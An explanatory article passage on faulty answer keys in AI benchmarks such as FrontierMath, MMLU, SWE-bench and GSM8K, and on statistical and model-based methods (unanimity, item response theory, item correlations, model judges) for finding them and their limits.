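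In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of these flags to be valid. Epoch finished the corrections in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 percent of the original 350. The faulty problems made up 43 percent of the three lower difficulty tiers and 38 percent of the highest, but Epoch had to remove 7 of the 19 faulty problems in the highest tier, compared with 5 of 128 in the lower tiers.

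The rise from 5 to 42 percent partly reflects changes in what Epoch counted. The benchmark had grown since 2024, and the 42 percent may include problems whose errors didn't affect the final answer, since Epoch said only about a third of the problems had fatal errors. But a third is still more than six times the original estimate.

A likely reason is that the reviewers of 2024 didn't have time to solve each problem from scratch, which could take a specialist a day, so they checked the author's solution instead. Models couldn't help, because the best ones solved less than 2 percent of the problems. By 2026, models could attempt every problem independently, a form of blind answering that would have taken mathematicians a great deal of time.

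When models scored below 2 percent, the wrong keys hardly affected the benchmark's main conclusion that the problems were far too hard for them. The errors would have mattered a great deal once models improved, because if a third of the keys were wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 67 percent.

#### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of specialist questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, started out with the same weaknesses. Its 3,000 questions came from nearly 1,000 specialists in more than a hundred subjects. The organisers rejected any question that leading models answered correctly, a filter like SimpleQA's. Reviewers with graduate training then gave feedback on each remaining question, and the organisers and further experts decided whether to approve it.

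Contributors had to explain their answers in detail, so reviewers could approve a key without working out the answer themselves. Few reviewers could have worked out the answers to questions on subjects as narrow as the tail bones of hummingbirds or the medieval pronunciation of Hebrew.

Phan and colleagues expected to find problems after release and planned a public review in which anyone could report them. Models at the time were little help in finding wrong keys because they scored below 10 percent. Their answers conflicted with more than nine keys in ten, so a conflict was almost no evidence that a key was wrong.

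### When the auditors are wrong

Auditors make mistakes too, and the effect of those mistakes depends on how common faulty items are. Suppose an auditor catches 80 percent of faulty items and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones.

| Items that are really faulty | Items the auditor condemns | Condemned items that are really faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.3% | 33% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% |
| 40% | 35% | 91% |

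This auditor would report more than twice the true error rate on a good benchmark, and two thirds of the reported faults would be false alarms. The same auditor would slightly understate the error rate of a very bad benchmark. False alarms can therefore distort an estimate like the 6.49 percent for MMLU much more than the 42 percent for FrontierMath. MMLU's auditors reduced this risk by tracing questions to their sources, which often settles whether a question is faulty.

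Auditors' verdicts also depend on what they know beforehand. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro could see the original solution from the start. This can make the tests look fairer than they are, because the tests fit that solution exactly. Knowing that a program has flagged the task can make the tests look less fair than they are. Nobody has measured the size of either bias on these benchmarks.

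Some auditors also have an interest in the result. OpenAI's models compete on both coding benchmarks, and the company looks better if the benchmarks are to blame for its models' failures. This is a reason to want the individual labels, but it doesn't make the findings implausible. OpenAI also reported faults that had inflated its own models' scores, and it twice withdrew support from benchmarks on which those models scored well.

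### Faults that a second answer would reveal

Having a second person answer the questions without seeing the key would have caught some of these faults before release, but it would have missed others no matter how many people took part.

| Fault | Example | Would a blind second answer reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | the American army and Ebola | usually, unless the second person makes the same mistake |
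| Missing context | law questions that don't name a country | only if the second person assumes a different country |
| Conflicting sources | SimpleQA questions with two documented answers | only if the second person consults a different source |
| Tests that are too strict | the function named "get_annotation" | usually, if the second person writes a complete solution and runs the tests |
| Tests that are too lenient | incomplete fixes that pass | no, because a correct solution passes as well |
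| Contamination | fixes that models know by heart | no |

The most common fault the auditors found in SWE-bench Verified was overly strict tests. The developers who screened the benchmark in 2024 rated the tasks but didn't have to solve any. An engineer who had fixed a problem without knowing the function name its tests required would have seen them fail within seconds.

This check would have been practical. One blind solution for each of the 500 tasks would have taken between about 100 and 500 hours, since the developers estimated that 196 of the tasks take less than 15 minutes and only 45 take more than an hour. The developers had already read and rated 1,699 tasks three times each.

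## Finding wrong keys from the answers of many models

Expert audits are slow and expensive, but anyone who has run several models on a benchmark already has several blind answers to every item. The simplest way to use them is to look for items where strong models agree with each other and disagree with the key.

In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used the answers of twelve models to look for wrong keys in MMLU. As EconoTimes reports, they gave 5,406 items to four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 items, all twelve models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance reached a verdict on 63 of the 69, and the key was wrong on all 63. The models' answer was right on 61 of them. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and on the second, experts chose an option that matched neither the key nor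 the models' answer.

One of the 69 items asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects American net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the textbook answer, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49 percent of MMLU items are faulty, so 69 items picked at random would contain four or five faulty ones. Their experts had already corrected 34 of the 69 disputed keys. Among the other 35, Yue and Vance found 29 more errors and left six cases unresolved.

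### Errors that unanimity misses

The 5,406 items included 85 keys that the earlier experts had corrected. The twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of these, so a search that relied on unanimity would have missed the other 51, or 60 percent. Such a search misses an error if even one model repeats the key's mistake. Leading models also differ more than their similar scores suggest. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found that they disagree with each other on 16 to 38 percent of the items in two hard benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

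The overlap between the two searches gives a rough idea of how many errors both missed. The experts found 34 of the 63 wrong keys that unanimity exposed, or 54 percent. If they checked all 5,406 items and found the same share of all the wrong keys, there would be about 160 in total, of which the two searches together found 114. The true total is probably higher, because an error that is obvious to experts is more likely to be obvious to models too.

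When all twelve models give the same answer and it differs from the key, an error in that key also can't affect how they rank against each other. Correcting the 61 keys on which the models were right adds 1.1 points to each model's score and leaves their order unchanged. A wrong key changes the order only if some models match it and others don't, so finding those keys requires a method that works when the models disagree with each other.

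### Item response theory

Psychologists developed *item response theory* to analyse exams. It estimates each test taker's ability and each item's properties from a single table of right and wrong answers. The most important properties are an item's *difficulty* (b), which is the ability at which a test taker has an even chance of getting it right, leaving guessing aside, and its *discrimination* (a), which is how steeply that chance rises with ability.

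A fuller version adds a floor, c, for lucky guesses, and a ceiling, d, for the best result that even an extremely able test taker can expect. For a model of ability θ, the probability of matching the key is then

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Average ability is 0, and most models fall between −2 and 2.

If the key is right, stronger models match it more often and the ceiling is close to 1. Stronger models match a wrong key less often because they find the true answer more often. A ceiling of 0 describes this case, with the curve falling from c towards 0 as ability rises. The table shows both curves for a four-option item with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25.

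| Model's ability | Chance of matching the key if d = 1 | Chance of matching the key if d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (weak) | 34% | 22% |
| 0 (average) | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 (strong) | 91% | 3% |

Suppose the weak model matches the key and the other two don't. Under the rising curve, the probability of this result is 0.34 × 0.375 × 0.09, or about 1.1 percent. Under the falling curve, it is 0.22 × 0.875 × 0.97, or about 19 percent. The answers are therefore about 16 times as likely if stronger models tend to avoid the keyed answer. With only three models this could still be an accident, but with dozens the evidence can become very strong.

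#### An audit with 114 models

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this comparison to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three consist of factual multiple-choice questions. In the other four, each item shows two or more responses to a request, and the key marks the best one. The panel had 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, and they left out models whose pattern of right and wrong answers nearly matched another's.

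They first estimated each model's ability from the 16,300 items on which better models generally did better, so that wrong keys wouldn't distort the scale. With the abilities fixed, they fitted two curves to each item, one with a ceiling of 1 and one with a ceiling of 0. They flagged the item if the curve with a ceiling of 0 fitted better.

The method flagged 874 items, of which 81 percent (about 710) were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95 percent had wrong keys when subjective items were left out. But there were about 18,300 unflagged items, and 3 percent of them is roughly 550 faulty items. By this estimate, the method missed more than 40 percent of all faulty items.

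GPT-5.4, a language model, gave the verdicts behind these percentages by judging whether the models that agreed with the key or those that disagreed had the better arguments. It was also one of the 114 models on the panel, but removing it hardly changed the order of the flagged items. A misconception that GPT-5.4 shares with the other strong models could still have made some correct keys look wrong, both in the flagging and in the verdict. When Land and Bikel read the top flagged items themselves, they found that GPT-5.4 caught many errors but sometimes judged a key correct when the item was a matter of taste.

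Many of the faults came from mechanical rules for making keys. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the response labeled as better says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Builders had copied other wrong keys from older datasets into new benchmarks without checking them.

Most of the method's success comes from giving more weight to strong models. When items were ranked by how often the ten strongest models missed the key, 91.5 percent of the top 200 had wrong keys, compared with 95 percent for the full method and 73.5 percent when all models' misses counted equally. A builder without a statistician can therefore get most of the benefit by counting the strongest models' misses. The number of models matters more than the choice between this count and the full method. Among the 100 most suspicious items, the full method's precision was 98 percent with 114 models,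 97 percent with 57, 85 percent with 15 and 71 percent with seven.

#### Hard items that look mislabelled

The method assumes that a stronger model is more likely to give the correct answer. This assumption fails on an item with a plausible wrong option if weak models answer at random while strong ones have learned enough to favor that option but not enough to reject it. The strong models then match the correct key less often than the weak ones, as they would if the key were wrong.

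Land and Bikel think this explains why their method flagged six of 165 GPQA items. One of them asks which of four molecules has a particular symmetry, and the models that disagreed with the key mostly chose the same molecule. Land and Bikel lacked the expertise to judge such questions, so they assumed that all GPQA keys were right, which makes the six flagged items false alarms by definition. Some of the keys may still be wrong. A researcher could settle the symmetry question by asking a chemist, but not by collecting more answers from the same models.

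### Items that don't fit the rest of the test

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used three simpler statistics, based on the usual practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average captures everything relevant about a model, a model that gets one item right should be more likely to get any other item right, so all items should be positively correlated. An item that correlates negatively with the others is therefore suspect.

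- The *item-total correlation* compares success on the item with the total score.
- The average *tetrachoric correlation* compares the item with every other item in turn. It treats each right or wrong answer as a cut-off on a hidden continuous scale.
- The *scalability coefficient* measures whether the item's links with all the others are stronger than chance would produce.

The researchers used the tetrachoric correlation to flag 50 items in each of nine benchmarks, and people with suitable knowledge reviewed them. For example, two licensed medical professionals checked the medical questions, and a native speaker checked the Thai ones. Precision was highest on one benchmark where 42 of the 50 flagged items (84 percent) had real faults, and lower on the other eight. Their review is stronger evidence than a model's verdict, but it covers only the most suspicious items.

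Some of these faults would be hard for a reviewer to notice without a hint. In one Thai question about the number of nouns in a passage, the correct answer is seven, but the software that converted the printed exam into text misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar one for three. In a safety benchmark, a request used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about an actual bird scored better than models that understood the slang.

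Other faults were in the grading, not the key. One question in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, asks for the price of 20 popsicles and four ice cream bars. The grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Among the first 100 GSM8K questions, reviewers found about 30 invalid ones, of which 28 had grading faults, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. Two raters who agreed on $7 would not have found the grading fault, because it appears only when the program grades a model's output.

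DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second afterward. This shows that a few faulty items can badly distort a ranking when most models score close to the maximum. The change in rank is weaker evidence about wrong keys, because grading faults were much more common than wrong keys in the reviewed sample and may account for much of the change.

The three statistics also assume that a benchmark measures one general ability. If an item requires a skill that otherwise strong models lack, success on it can be negatively correlated with success on other items even though the key is right. Truong and colleagues show mathematically that this can happen when a test mixes different skills. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models provide less evidence.

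### When models make the same mistake

Agreement among models, like agreement among people, is poor evidence when errors are shared. Suppose 3 percent of a benchmark's keys are wrong and the models unanimously disagree with 40 percent of those, as in the MMLU study. The table shows how the value of unanimous disagreement as evidence of a wrong key depends on how often the models all make the same mistake on an item whose key is correct.

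| Sound items on which all models give the same wrong answer | Flagged items whose key is really wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 5% | 20% |

MMLU is in the first row because, even if all six unresolved keys were right, the models would have shared a mistake on only about 0.1 percent of the items. Shared mistakes are much more common on harder benchmarks. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions for which all eight candidate answers were identical. On three established benchmarks, between 13 and 22 percent of these unanimous answers disagreed with the key. On MedXpertQA, which is designed for experts, 79 percent did. Since 29 percent of MedXpertQA's questions produced a unanimous answer, anyone who treated every such disagreement as a wrong key would reject about 23 percent of the benchmark.

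Models often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that both missed an item gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) attributes such errors to overlapping training data and similar training objectives. Choosing models from different companies doesn't necessarily make their errors less similar. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

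In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) audited MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9 percent), every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, which differed from the key. The researchers call these questions "candidates" and leave the verdict to human reviewers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 26 to 27 percent when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions.

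The panel had only three models, two of them small, and the candidates were most common among questions about fine visual detail. Small models may well misread the same details, so many of these keys could be right. The 8.9 percent is similar to the error rate other researchers found by relabelling MMStar, but two searches can produce similar totals while identifying different items.

Minor choices in the software can also change the result substantially. An early version of Degtiarev and colleagues' program sometimes filled in the keyed answer instead of the model's, and fixing this multiplied the number of unanimous conflicts by eleven. The method also works poorly on yes-or-no questions, because any two models that are wrong must give the same answer.

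Models, like raters, have to answer separately. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) tested this on 11,094 medical questions. When Qwen3-32B agents consulted each other, the share of questions with a unanimous answer rose from 67.6 to 94.2 percent, but the share with a unanimous wrong answer also rose, from 14.8 to 27.0 percent.

### Models as judges of the key

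A model can also examine an item and judge the key directly, as a human auditor would. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, describes an audit in which three model judges reviewed 69,168 items from 15 sets of Arabic benchmark questions. The researchers removed the 3,634 items (5.3 percent) that all three flagged. One key gave the number of NATO members as 15, although the alliance now has 32. Another item, about Arab culture, had three equally plausible options but only one keyed answer.

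Requiring all three judges to agree protects sound items but lets many faulty ones through. If each judge independently flagged 80 percent of the faulty items, all three would flag only 51 percent of them. Sound items are also less protected when the judges make the same mistake, because all three will then agree to remove a sound item. The researchers released the discarded items along with the cleaned benchmarks, so Arabic speakers can check the judges' decisions.

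*From Small to Large* (2026) used a more careful procedure for a medical benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the keys of 612 questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models had missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve had solved. The researchers shuffled the groups together. For each question, Opus 5.5 chose its own answer before rating the key, without seeing the other models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then examined all 136 objections and rejected 11.

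On 94 of the questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight gave the same alternative answer. The objection to the key survived review on 59 of these, or 63 percent. On the other 35, the models may have shared a mistake. The published totals imply that at most six objections survived among the 60 questions that all the models solved, so Opus 5.5 wasn't objecting to every key.

Removing all 125 doubtful questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but left the ranking almost unchanged. The only change was that two DeepSeek models were no longer tied. The verdicts still came from models, and the researchers released the questions and arguments for clinicians to review.

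### Items that need a person

Disagreement between models often points to an ambiguous item rather than a wrong key. In the medical audit, objections to 60 of the 445 questions on which the leading models disagreed survived. The reviewers classified 39 of these 60 questions as ambiguous or flawed and 15 as having an equally defensible alternative answer. They classified only four keys as wrong and two as outdated. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar link in text classification. The average agreement of 13 models with a human rater was about 0.89 on texts where two other people agreed, but 0.66 where those two disagreed.

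Models' answers can help a benchmark builder find ambiguous items, but they can't determine which answers the benchmark should accept. For example, if the key is meant to record what parents find acceptable, the evidence has to come from parents, no matter how many models favour one label.

Some wrong keys produce no disagreement among models. In Land and Bikel's data, all the generative models gave the keyed answer to more than 1,600 items, so the method had no disagreement to use. A wrong key among those items would look correct if it repeated a common misconception or if the models had memorised it during training.

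Such silent errors are common enough to matter. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models look for certain loan conditions in 15,600 company filings. About one in twenty of the filings in which all four found none did contain a qualifying condition. All 16 misses in the sample came from rules the models shared, such as which part of the filing to read. A reviewer who checked only the disputed filings would not have caught these errors.

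### Adding models to a human check

A builder can use model answers to find particular items that deserve another look, whereas rater agreement gives an average for the dataset. Model answers are also cheap to collect for every item, including specialist questions that few people can answer, and a builder can repeat the search as better models appear. If three raters accepted a wrong key because they all used the same outdated website, the builder may still spot the error from the answers of models that learned the newer fact.

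Known wrong keys can also help detect contamination. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with 78 percent of the suspicious keys in the preference benchmarks, while similar models agreed with 38 percent. It may have seen those keys in training, or it may have learned the same superficial habits that produced them. Both explanations are reasons to put less trust in its high benchmark score.

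Replacing a key with the answer most models give would turn the benchmark into a test of agreement with current models. Suppose that ten difficult items have correct keys and that every current model gives the same wrong answer to each. If the builder changes those keys, the first model to get the items right will lose ten points. Deleting the items is less harmful, but it removes the evidence that the new model is better. A reviewer should therefore overturn a key only with a source, a calculation or an argument, and the number of models whose answers differ from the key should only determine which items the reviewer sees first.

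The reviewer also needs to see a random sample of items on which the models match the key, mixed in with the disputed ones. An audit limited to items that all the models miss can only raise their scores, because it never checks for points they gained by matching a wrong key.
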